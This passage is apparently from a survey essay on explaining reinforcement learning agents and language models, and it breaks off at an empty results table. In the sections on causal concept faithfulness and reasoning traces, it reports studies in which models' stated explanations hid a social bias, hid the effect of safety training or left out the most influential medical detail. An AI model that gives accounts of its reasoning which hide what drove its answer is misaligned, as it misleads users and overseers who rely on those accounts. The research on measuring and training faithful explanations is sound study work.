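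### Predicting when the reward will come

A Q-value also hides when the agent will receive its rewards. Towers and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. In temporal reward decomposition, the network outputs a separate prediction for each coming step:

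| Route | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points, but the agent prefers to go down because it gets most of the points sooner. In longer tasks, the network predicts the next N steps separately and adds a final number for everything after them:

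Q(s, a) = E[r₀] + E[γr₁] + … + E[γᴺ⁻¹rₙ₋₁] + E[all later discounted rewards]

with rₙ₋₁ standing for the reward of the last separate step.

Towers and colleagues applied this to Atari games and predicted rewards 40 steps ahead. The agent predicted a reward every 8 or 9 steps in Space Invaders and about every 15 steps in Breakout. This fits the games, where the player can shoot aliens or break bricks only every so often. The researchers limited each reward to 0 or 1, so the predicted reward was also the probability of getting one. In one Space Invaders scene, the agent confidently predicted rewards 6 and 15 steps away, but spread its predictions of the next two over several steps.

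The predictions also allow contrastive explanations. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers compared firing with doing nothing. The predicted reward came sooner after firing, and the two predictions were the same after that. One could therefore answer "why did it fire?" by saying that firing saved a little time but made no lasting difference. The two Q-values alone would not have shown that the actions differed only in when the reward came.

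The designer only chooses how far ahead to predict and doesn't have to name anything. But "a reward in six steps" doesn't tell the user what the reward is for. A user has to know Space Invaders to guess that the agent is about to hit an alien. If the designer chooses too short a period, the reward that matters may fall into the final number, which doesn't show when the reward will come.

This method also changes the agent. Towers and colleagues trained a new agent to imitate and improve on an already trained one, which took about seven hours per run. In one set of runs, the new agents scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games tested, for example 399 instead of 387 in Breakout. Agents with similar scores can still choose different actions in the same situation, so the explanation strictly applies only to the new agent.

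*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines both ideas in a method that predicts each named part of the reward for each future step. The method can predict events instead of rewards. If an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, its expected value is its probability, so the output could show that a crash is most likely four steps from now. Users would probably understand this more easily than a predicted reward, but the designer has to define the events.

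### Tracing an action to its consequences

Users can also ask what an action will change in the world. In 2018, van der Waa and colleagues proposed contrastive explanations in terms of expected consequences. For the skull, such an explanation might be "Jumping leads to the ladder and then the key, while walking left leads to death." It doesn't have to identify the condition that makes walking left fatal. Someone still has to name the consequences, and the explanation will leave out any that have no name.

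*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) also explains how an action brings about its consequences. The designer first draws a graph of named variables, with arrows showing which variables influence which others and through which actions. The main example is a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. In its graph, building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which leads through another variable to destroyed units and buildings.

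The program then learns from recorded play how much each action changes each variable. Suppose that the agent builds a supply depot and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The program answers in four steps:

1. It follows the arrows from the agent's action to the end of each chain.
2. It does the same for the user's alternative, and uses the learned equations to estimate the conditions under which that action would be the best choice.
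3. It shortens each chain to its first and last links.
4. It reports the variables whose values differ between the two cases, together with the end of the agent's chain.

In the example, the agent has one supply depot, and the program calculates that barracks would be the better choice if the agent had three. The program therefore answers that the agent needs more supply depots because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

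Madumal and colleagues include goals in their explanations because psychological research suggests that goals matter most when people explain actions. They consider rewards unsuitable as goals because rewards are "merely numbers", so they use the variables that directly produce the reward. This makes the answer readable, but the goal comes from the designer's graph, so the program would give the same answer for an agent that had only learned a fixed building order.

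The researchers tested whether their model could predict the agent's next action. The best version was right 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft II, and the best versions in five standard test tasks were right between 56.9 and 86.0 per cent of the time. The researchers call the overall results reasonable, and most are well above guessing. But in a taxi task, even the best version was right only 74.2 per cent of the time. In the remaining quarter or so of cases, it predicted a different action from the one the agent took, so it's hard to trust its account of why the agent acted as it did.

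An incomplete graph can produce a wrong explanation without warning. Suppose the agent builds barracks because an enemy is approaching, but the graph has no variable for the enemy. The arrows still lead from the barracks to destroyed units, so the program will output the explanation that the agent builds barracks in order to destroy more units. The search for missing preconditions can at least signal that the vocabulary is too small, by running out of candidates.

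Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that having to supply the graph is a weakness. They argue that specifying the direction of each influence is much easier than modelling the whole game, and that the data can help to check those directions. The work still grows quickly with the size of the task. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) formulates these models with one equation for every combination of action and variable, so four actions and nine variables need 36. Saulières mentions a 2023 extension that doesn't need the graph in advance. Even with that extension, someone has to choose variables that users will recognise.

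### Describing when the agent takes an action

A person working beside a robot may want to predict what it will do, and a rule can be more useful for this than the reason for one decision. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system that lets robots describe their own policies and answer questions about them. The system works for both hand-written control programs and deep reinforcement learning, and Hayes and Shah designed it partly to help non-experts find faults.

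The designer supplies predicates, which are statements about the situation that are either true or false. The system records which predicates hold when the agent takes the action in question and which hold when it doesn't. It then looks for the shortest logical formula that separates the two groups. Suppose that it has recorded these situations in the skull game:

| Skull on the left | On a ladder | Holding the key | Action |
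|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Jump |
| Yes | No | Yes | Jump |
| No | No | No | Walk |
| No | No | Yes | Walk |
| Yes | Yes | No | Climb |

The first two rows differ only in whether the agent has the key, so the key doesn't matter for jumping. The other two predicates matter, because the agent walks when there is no skull and climbs when it is on a ladder. A sentence template turns the result into "The agent jumps when there is a skull on the left and it is not on a ladder."

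This method is fully post hoc, since it requires only observations of what the agent does, and it covers many situations at once. However, the formula doesn't include the agent's purpose. Users will probably conclude that the agent jumps to avoid the skull, but the same formula would fit an agent that gets points for jumping over skulls.

If the designer forgot to include a predicate for the skull, the rows for jumping and walking would look the same, and no formula could separate them. The system could report this as a sign that a predicate is missing. The omission is worse if another predicate happens to coincide with the skull. If skulls only appeared on the lowest platform during the recording, the system might report that the agent jumps when it is on the lowest platform. The user would then make wrong predictions when a skull appeared somewhere else.

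Adding more predicates to be safe can make the search for the shortest formula much longer. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, state that this search takes up to about 3ⁿ / ln n steps for n predicates, or roughly 26,000 steps for 10 predicates and 1.2 billion for 20. They therefore use knowledge of the task to select the relevant predicates for each question. This keeps the search manageable, but the selection could leave out the condition that matters.

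Boggess and colleagues extend this kind of explanation to teams in which each agent has its own policy and sees only its surroundings, such as robots searching for disaster victims. The order in which such a team completed its tasks is often unclear because the agents share no clock. For each recorded or simulated episode, the program draws a diagram in which an arrow from one task to another means the first came earlier. If no path connects two tasks, their order is unknown.

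The program expresses this uncertainty in its answers. If a user asks when agents 2 and 4 complete task C, it might answer that task A must be completed and that task B "may need to be completed". It can also answer what the agents do after task C, and it again distinguishes between tasks that will certainly follow and tasks that may follow.

The word "must" is too strong here. If the agents always happened to complete task A before task C, task A would look necessary even if they could have skipped it. This error is less likely in Sreedharan and colleagues' search for preconditions because it randomly samples situations beyond those the policy leads to.

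The diagrams are much smaller than the summaries that Boggess and colleagues compared them with. For nine agents and seven tasks, a diagram had 8 nodes, while a summary from an existing method that describes each agent separately had 534. This is probably partly because each diagram describes one episode, while the existing method combined 100 episodes.

### Agents with explicit subgoals

Some agents contain something closer to a goal. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a high-level policy chooses a subtask, such as "get the key", and a low-level policy chooses the individual actions to carry it out. If the designer has named the subtasks, a program can answer "why is the agent climbing the ladder?" by looking up the current subtask instead of inferring a purpose from the agent's behaviour.

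Saulières lists 20 works of this kind, 12 of which aim to make the policy interpretable. In some, the subtasks have labels or descriptions in ordinary language. In others, a planning program chooses the subtasks, so the high-level plan already consists of symbols. In 2023, Rietz and colleagues combined subtasks with reward decomposition, which makes it possible to explain both the overall policy and individual actions.

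These explanations work only if the designer builds the agent this way from the start, so they don't help users of an ordinary network that is already trained. A subtask's name can also overstate what the agent has learned. A low-level policy called "get the key" may have learned only to go where the key usually is, and the program would still report that the agent is getting the key.

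## Explanations written by language models

A program can learn to name a purpose for an action from what people say in similar situations, without looking up a subtask, a reward or a precondition. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) did this for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river with floating logs. They call the resulting sentences rationalisations because they justify an action the way a person who had taken it would. They say the sentences need not reflect how the agent decided.

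Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which produced 225 pairs of actions and remarks. From these, the researchers built a grammar, a set of rules that generates a fitting sentence for any move. They then trained a translation network to produce such a sentence from the state of the game and the move. On three maps, its output matched the right rule in 69 to 80 per cent of test cases, compared with 17 to 20 per cent for always choosing the most common rule. These scores measure how well the network learned the grammar and don't take the agent's reasons into account.

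The researchers also had 53 people rank three robots that moved identically. One gave rationalisations, one only announced its moves and one displayed numbers. People were most satisfied with the robot that gave rationalisations, and one participant felt able to get into its mind.

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, dropped the grammar and trained a model directly on what 60 players said about more than 2,000 moves. A typical output was "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." One version received only the 7-by-7 window around the frog, which was enough for a reinforcement learning agent to play well. The other received the whole board. In ratings by 128 people, explanations from both versions scored higher than remarks picked at random from the players but lower than the best human ones. In a second study with 65 people, 48 said the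 whole-board version gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the other version.

People preferred explanations that could mention information an agent with the smaller window would never have received. The moves in the rating study came from human players, so there was no agent's decision to compare the explanations with. The ratings are therefore evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness.

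### Putting a computed explanation into words

Large language models have made it much easier to produce explanations in words that users understand. Suppose a user reads "The agent jumped because there was a skull on the left." A language model could have written this after another program found the missing precondition, or after reading a record of the agent's moves. It could also have been playing the game itself and explaining its own choice. The sentence is the same in each case, but its connection to the cause of the jump is different.

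*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to put explanations computed by other programs into words. The agent being explained controls two pumps in a system of four connected water tanks and has to keep the lower two tanks at set levels. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and one copy of GPT-4.1 picks a tool to answer it. The tools can estimate how much each measurement influenced the pumps, split the expected reward into parts, or simulate an alternative. Another copy of GPT-4.1 then describes the result alongside the tool's graphs.

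The user's alternative can be vague, such as "Why not act more conservatively?" The system turns the word into a smoothing factor α and calculates

new voltage now = new voltage before + α · (agent's voltage now − new voltage before)

If the agent raises a pump from 2 to 4 volts at once, the conservative version with α = 0.3 raises it to 2.6, then 3.02, and so on. The simulator shows what would happen to the tanks. This ties the word "conservative" to the system's data, but the designers chose its meaning. A user who meant "keep the tanks well below the rim" would instead learn what happens when the voltage changes more gradually.

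Users can also propose a different way of controlling the pumps, such as simply switching them on and off. GPT-4.1 then writes a program for it, checks that the program does what the user asked and corrects any errors.

With a few examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1 chose the right tool for 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions. The smallest model tested did so for 85.0 per cent without examples. These figures measure only the choice of tool, not whether the written explanations are correct. The researchers judged the wording themselves on selected examples and did not test it on users.

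A sentence from TalkToAgent gives the real cause of the agent's decision only if the tool's output describes the agent correctly and the sentence matches that output. A developer can check the sentence against the output, but TalkToAgent has no step that does this. Its instructions also require GPT-4.1 to relate the result to a description of the tanks, so a sentence could include a plausible physical cause that no tool had computed.

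*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) applies a conversational approach to planning. In its study, 131 participants worked on a plan with the help of explanations, 66 of them in a group with a language model, and could earn a bonus for reaching a better plan. This tests whether explanations are useful, a stricter standard than whether people like them. But the study kept only people who had used the explanations and found at least one workable plan, so it can't show how well the system helps people who get stuck.

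### Explaining an agent from records of its behaviour

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, need only examples of the situations an agent was in and what it did. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no conditions, to imitate the agent.
2. For the action in question, follow the tree from the top to the predicted action and list the conditions along the way.
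3. Give this list to a language model, together with a description of the task, and ask for an explanation.

The decision tree is a surrogate for the agent. This approach is well established, and Saulières lists 17 earlier works that imitate a learned policy with a decision tree. The language model makes the tree's conditions easier to read.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rescue mission in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents dealt with rubble and victims as soon as they found them, while others explored every room first. Many single moves fit both strategies. A human expert checked whether GPT-4's explanations identified the strategy behind 20 such moves by agents that explored first. The explanations identified it 90 per cent of the time when GPT-4 received the list of conditions, but never when it received a plain record of situations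 and actions or no record at all. In those two cases, it described the agents as trying to rescue people as quickly as possible.

The Frogger sentences had the same weakness. A language model that lacks information about the agent will describe what a sensible person would do in that situation. The tree corrected this for the overall strategy, but the explanations were still right about the agent's specific goal for only 35 per cent of the ambiguous moves.

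The researchers also asked 29 people to predict the agents' next moves. Reading these explanations roughly quadrupled the odds of a correct prediction compared with no explanation. Participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained invented facts. Some even liked explanations that they knew didn't fit the agent's strategy, because those explanations would have been valid for a different agent. Relying on users to catch errors would therefore be a mistake.

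The agents in the annotated tests followed hand-written rules, which gave the researchers a correct answer to compare with. A decision tree can imitate such rules easily, so the method may do worse on a neural network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation is not guaranteed to match the agent's actual decision process, but argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful. That is reasonable for someone who wants to anticipate a robot's next move, but less reasonable for an engineer who needs the actual cause of an accident.

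In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a language model to explain agents' decisions, using rewards modelled on how people judge explanations. Human and AI evaluators predicted the decisions more accurately from this model's explanations than from those of models trained with comparable methods. This test shows that the explanations help predict an agent's decisions, but not that they correctly describe why the agent made them.

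### Sarkar's case against self-explanation

A language model can explain its own answer directly, without a separate tool or decision tree. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that such an explanation has no connection to how the model produced the answer.

When a user asks a language model to explain an answer it has given, the model runs again and predicts, word by word, a text that suits the request. According to Sarkar, this run doesn't inspect the parameters or activations that produced the answer, so the explanation can't report what they did and has no more authority than any other output. Asking for the answer and the reason in one prompt doesn't help, because the stated reason still isn't based on the mechanism that produced the answer. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

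Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that they were real. Sarkar proposes that systems should respond to "why?" with a disclaimer and then offer arguments for and against the answer, which people can judge on their merits. For example, someone who gets a spreadsheet formula from a language model mostly needs to know what the formula does, and the model can describe that even if it can't explain how it produced the formula.

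This advice is sensible, but "cannot" in his title is too strong. His argument holds only if the model has no access to information about how it produced the answer. Most language models are transformer networks, which compute each new word partly from internal values calculated for earlier words, so some of that information could be available. Experiments are needed to show whether a model uses it.

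Sarkar also counts LIME as a genuine explanation, although the method only changes a classifier's input and observes the output. Researchers can test a language model's explanation of its own behavior in the same way.

### Measuring causal concept faithfulness

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's explanations mention the concepts that influence its answers. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was more qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, each with a short description. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender.

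To measure such mismatches, they compare two numbers for each concept in a question. The causal concept effect (CE) is how much the model's answers change when the concept changes:

CE = average over new values of Σ P_new(y) · ln(P_new(y) / P_old(y))

The sum runs over the possible answers y. P_old(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and P_new(y) its probability after the change. The CE is zero if the change makes no difference. For the swap of genders,

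CE = 0.70 · ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 · ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations, for the original and the changed questions, that present the concept as an influence. It is zero for gender. The model's causal concept faithfulness on a question is the correlation between CE and EE across the question's concepts. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly mention the concepts that matter most, and negative if they mostly mention the ones that matter least.

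A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts, rewrites the questions and judges which concepts each explanation cites. The researchers collect 50 answers to each version of a question. Because this is a small sample, they estimate the concepts' effects for all the questions jointly, using a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man who are helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checks the oven. The model has to say who is "generally incompetent", and it may answer that this can't be determined. Each cell gives the CE followed by the EE:

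| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 1.00 | 0.03 / 0.55 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 / 0.02 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.03 / 0.10 |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the men's wealth, even though it affected the answers most. They always cited what the men were doing, which had little effect. For this question, the plain correlation between the three pairs of numbers is −0.50. The reported value of −0.34 is closer to zero because the statistical model also uses data from the other questions.

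Claude's score shows a weakness of the measure. None of the changes affected its answers much, so its explanations had hardly any influence to report. A correlation means little in that case, and the estimate for Claude ranges from −0.18 to 1.00.

All three models nearly always chose "undetermined" for the original question. The GPT models explained this by calling the situation ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help, although the situation was no clearer. Matton and colleagues infer that safety training makes the models decline to pick anyone when a question mentions social groups, and that the explanations don't mention this. In other cases, the explanations concealed a bias for or against a group.

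The researchers applied the method to 30 questions from a test of social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. These are the average faithfulness scores, with 90 per cent credible intervals:

| Questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

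The oldest model has the highest scores, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. A higher score also doesn't make a model safer to rely on. GPT-3.5 was more likely than GPT-4o to hide a social bias, while GPT-4o was more likely to hide the effect of safety training, which is arguably less harmful to hide.

The medical results are more worrying because doctors could act on misleading explanations. One question describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival influenced Claude's answer most, with a causal effect (CE) of 0.32, but its explanations never mentioned it. At least 96 per cent of them cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, which had smaller effects (CEs of 0.07 and 0.10).

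The method can underestimate the influence of concepts that carry the same information. If two symptoms point to the same diagnosis, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model relies on both. To address this, Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts together. GPT-4o also sometimes made mistakes when rewriting the questions.

### Text that comes before the answer

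Many newer models write a long intermediate text, often called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. This text is part of the model's input when it produces the answer, so it can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. It is not necessarily an accurate record of how the model decided, although it is easy to read as one.

The group that proposed the symbolic interface strongly opposes this reading. Its paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025), argues that calling the text "reasoning" or "thinking" is wishful and gives users false confidence. Training usually rewards a model for a correct final answer, regardless of the intermediate text. Training can also make that text more readable. R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mixed English and Chinese in its intermediate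 text, and DeepSeek then trained the released version, R1, to do this less.

DeepSeek also reported an "aha moment", when its model wrote "aha" partway through a problem as if it had realised something. Kambhampati and colleagues object that the model has no inner state that could change in this way, and that the only difference at the next step is one more word in its input. Their objection is a good reason not to infer a sudden insight, but the word may still affect the model's answer, since an extra word in the input can change everything the model writes afterwards.

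They limit their claim to what users can learn from reading the text. They don't object to studying how the text helps the model, and they exclude commands to other programs, which must have a definite meaning to work. They also distinguish the text from the tidied summaries that some companies show instead, which they compare to the justifications people give after the fact.

Their main experimental support comes from mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small language models from scratch to find the shortest path through a grid of 30 by 30 cells. The training texts contained a log of A\*, a standard search program, followed by the solution. A\* always continues from the cell with the lowest value of

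f = g + h

where g is the number of steps taken to reach the cell and h is an estimate of the steps remaining. The log lists each cell with both numbers, so a program can check whether every step in a model's own log is valid. Ordinary prose doesn't allow such a check.

The models often reached correct solutions after writing invalid logs. Other models, trained on logs swapped between mazes so that each log was unrelated to its problem, performed about as well as those trained on correct logs, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Further training with rewards for correct solutions improved the solutions but not the logs. The length of a log was also only weakly related to how much computation the maze required.

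A model can benefit from writing intermediate text that makes no sense as an argument for its answer. It is less clear how far this applies to large models trained on ordinary language, whose answers might depend more on what the text says. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025), when an intermediate result in the text was replaced with a different value, later steps and the final answer often changed to match. The paper also reports that models could store such results in special symbols that no reader could interpret, without an obvious loss of performance.

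These findings are compatible because a number in the text can determine the answer even if the sentences around it don't describe what the network computed. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the text is an important part of the process and can sometimes be read as logical steps, but is not a faithful explanation of the computation. A user who wants to know whether a particular sentence mattered would have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

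### Training models to report what influenced them

If changing the input reveals what influenced an answer, developers can use the result to train the model's explanations. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how. The training program inserts something into a question and has the model answer and explain both versions. It then records two facts:

- influence, which is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it didn't
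- mention, which is 1 if the explanation of the new answer cites the insertion and 0 if it doesn't.

The rewards encourage the model to mention an insertion if, and only if, it changed the answer. The corresponding test is the correlation between influence and mention over many questions. Suppose that 20 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the model mentions 15 of these 20 and 10 of the other 80. The correlation is then

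(15 · 70 − 5 · 10) / √(20 · 80 · 25 · 75) ≈ 0.58

A model can't score well by mentioning every insertion, because its explanations would then be unrelated to what changed the answer.

This is the best reply to Sarkar's argument. It requires only that the model's statements about what influenced it turn out to be correct, whether or not the model can observe its own workings. A thermometer reading is likewise informative because it is correct. Training could create the connection he says is missing, and testing could show how strong it is.

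Matton and colleagues' results give this reply some support, since all six average scores were above zero without any such training. However, a positive score doesn't prove self-knowledge. In the questions about social bias, details such as time and place rarely affected the answers and the explanations rarely mentioned them, but an outsider could also have guessed that these details mattered little. A harder test would measure whether a model describes the influences on its answers better than a different model that is given the same questions and answers.

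The training has a similar problem. A model might learn to mention insertions that usually change answers or that look out of place. It could then score well on insertions and still leave out a job candidate's gender, which is an ordinary part of the question. If the model's answers vary between runs, a single pair of answers may also differ by chance, and the program would then reward the model for citing something that had no effect.

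In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human participants see a model's answer to one question and guess its answer to a related one, first without and then with an explanation. They have to predict the model's answer even if they think it is wrong, which makes it harder for an explanation to improve their guesses just by sounding sensible. However, the explanation is about the related question, so it could help by giving the answer away.

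The models measured in these studies are also older than the ones people now use. Matton and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and the 2026 training paper illustrates its method with Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025. These results may not hold for the leading models of 2026, which differ in size and training. A developer who wants to show users a current model's stated reasons would have to rerun the tests on that model, with the kinds of questions those users ask.

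## Whether people understand the system better

Researchers who try out explanations on people measure four different things. Take the explanation that moving left fails because there is a skull on the left:

- Preference: would a player choose this explanation over another one?
- Self-reported understanding: does the player say that it helped?
- Success at a task: does the player do better at the game afterwards?
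- Prediction: can the player now tell what the agent will do next, or what goal it is pursuing?

The most direct test of whether people understand the agent is whether they can predict what it will do. A player can like an explanation, or feel sure they understood it, and still be wrong about the agent. Playing better shows that the player has learned something about the game, but the agent may play it quite differently. Many researchers don't involve users at all. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

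### Which explanation people prefer

Sreedharan and colleagues showed 20 students an agent's plan in Montezuma's Revenge, an alternative plan that fails, and two explanations of the failure. One showed the state in which the alternative failed and stated that the action was impossible there. The other named the missing concept. Nineteen of the 20 students found the explanation with the concept more useful, a result that would be very unlikely if they had no preference (p ≈ 0.00004, two-sided binomial test).

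The researchers had wondered whether people would prefer the plainer explanation because it was shorter. People did not prefer it, but it was a weak alternative because it gave no reason for the failure.

Another 20 students compared two explanations of why an alternative plan in Sokoban cost too much. One listed the exact cost of every step, and the other linked the costs to concepts. The paper's main table reports that 16 of the 20 preferred the explanation with concepts, while its appendix gives 14. Only the higher count is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.012, compared with p ≈ 0.12 for 14). The paper's p-values, 0.00000001 for failed actions and 0.03 for costs, don't match a standard binomial test for any of these counts.

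The completeness ratings suggest that 14 is correct. Participants rated the completeness of their chosen explanation from 1 to 5, and the concept explanations of cost averaged 3.214. Fourteen whole-number ratings can produce this average (45 divided by 14), but 16 can't. It is therefore doubtful that people prefer concepts to a plain list of costs. Even the concept explanations of failed actions averaged only about 3.5 for completeness.

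The participants weren't typical users either. They were in their mid-twenties on average, and half had taken an AI class or knew something about AI. The main text describes them all as graduate students, but the appendix says nine of those who judged the cost explanations were undergraduates.

### Solving the game with an explanation

Sreedharan and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people with a task. Students played a version of Sokoban in which pushing the box fails unless a switch is on. They had three minutes, and the fastest could earn a bonus. Whenever a push failed, the game showed an explanation and sent the player back to the start. For one group, the explanation named the missing concept. The other group saw a saliency map and was told that an AI agent would focus on the highlighted parts. These parts always included the switch.

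| | Concept explanations (23 people) | Saliency maps (25 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 43.8 ± 12.6 seconds | 134.2 ± 61.7 seconds | 0.021 |
| Average number of steps | 35.9 ± 9.7 | 52.6 ± 11.1 | 0.038 |

The group with concepts finished in a third of the time, but a few very slow players in the map group may account for much of the difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the map group's time (the ± figure) is too wide for everyone to have kept to the three-minute limit, so at least one player must have taken nearly five minutes. The step counts are probably a better guide, and they show a smaller advantage, with the map group needing about 47 per cent more steps.

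It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from concepts. The text named the condition that the player had to meet, while the map only marked a region, so the player had to work out what to do there. A sentence such as "try the switch first" might have worked just as well without any search for preconditions. Both groups had studied five concepts beforehand, which may have helped the concept group more because its explanations used them. The study does suggest that telling people which condition is missing helps them more than highlighting where to look.

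The researchers collected 60 responses and discarded 12 from people who had not reported looking at the explanation. This makes sense for measuring how an explanation affects people who read it, but it could have biased the comparison if the people who ignored their explanations differed between the two groups. The result also doesn't apply to users who skip explanations, who may have made up a fifth of the respondents in this study.

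The players learned a rule of the game, but nobody asked them what the agent would do or why. Learning the rule may be enough for a user who wants to know why a plan is impossible, but it isn't enough for someone who has to decide whether to let the agent play unsupervised.

### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues tested how well people could predict an agent's actions in StarCraft II. They recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five short clips of the agent playing. One group received no explanations. A second could ask "why?" and "why not?" and received answers from the causal graph, and a third received answers from a more detailed graph. The fourth learned only which variables an action was likely to increase. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action.

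Each of the eight predictions earned two points if correct and one point if the answer was "I don't know", so the maximum was 16. The group that received causal explanations averaged 10.90 points, compared with 8.53 for the group with no explanations (p = 0.006) and 8.97 for the group that learned only about relevant variables (p = 0.034). The averages barely changed when the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", so causal explanations raised correct predictions from about 4.2 out of eight with no explanations to about 5.5. People who received the more detailed graph averaged 10.20 points, which was not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.097).

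Half of the clips could be explained by a chain of causes that participants had already seen, but with different values. The other half required them to combine several chains, and they did only slightly worse on those. So participants had learned something they could apply to new situations.

They did not report understanding the agent significantly better, though. On a five-point scale, the causal group rated its understanding 0.33 points higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.50). Its trust in the agent did not differ significantly either. With 30 people per group, the study could have missed a small difference, but people's ratings of their own understanding would not, on their own, have shown a clear benefit.

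Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward decomposition on 124 students who had never taken an AI course. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent must attack one of four objects each turn. On each of 14 turns, participants guessed the agent's choice and then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more. The others also saw bars for the six parts of the expected reward, saliency maps, or both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

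People who had seen both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Judging from the test results, the difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is fairly large. Participants who saw reward bars, with or without maps, also scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The effect of the maps was weaker and not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.086).

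The reward bars helped some participants notice a fault. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its own side at random, and it had learned to predict penalties for attacking its own side even when it attacked an enemy. Eight people noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars. A developer would want to know about such an error, but it is hard to find by watching the agent's moves, because the trained agent appeared never to attack its own side unless it had no other option.

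Better descriptions did not reliably lead to better predictions. On three of the 14 turns, participants with both kinds of explanation predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. People with no explanations often used a simple rule, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy, which was right on some turns. Those with both tried to take everything into account, and some complained that it was confusing. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. On another turn, nobody who had seen only the reward bars predicted correctly. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these participants needed the maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

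People can therefore learn from an explanation what an agent values in general without being able to predict a particular move. Anderson and colleagues conclude that different situations call for different explanations and recommend offering them on demand. This seems sensible, especially since at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly on four of the turns.

Studies of explanations for game agents are still often small. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes a test of causal explanations with eight experienced strategy players, who averaged more than 1,000 hours of play. A study like this can show what experts think of the explanations, but it can't measure how much the explanations help, and newcomers to the game may react very differently.

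### Recognising the agent's goal

Towers and colleagues tested whether people can tell from an explanation which goal an agent is pursuing. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One agent earned rewards for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it survived, so its best strategy was to lose a life quickly.

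One hundred people recruited online each saw four kinds of explanation. For each kind, they identified the agent's goal in four situations and stated how confident they were. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Afterwards, participants rated how well they had understood the explanations.

| Explanation | Goals identified correctly | Correct when confident or very confident | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
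|---|---|---|---|
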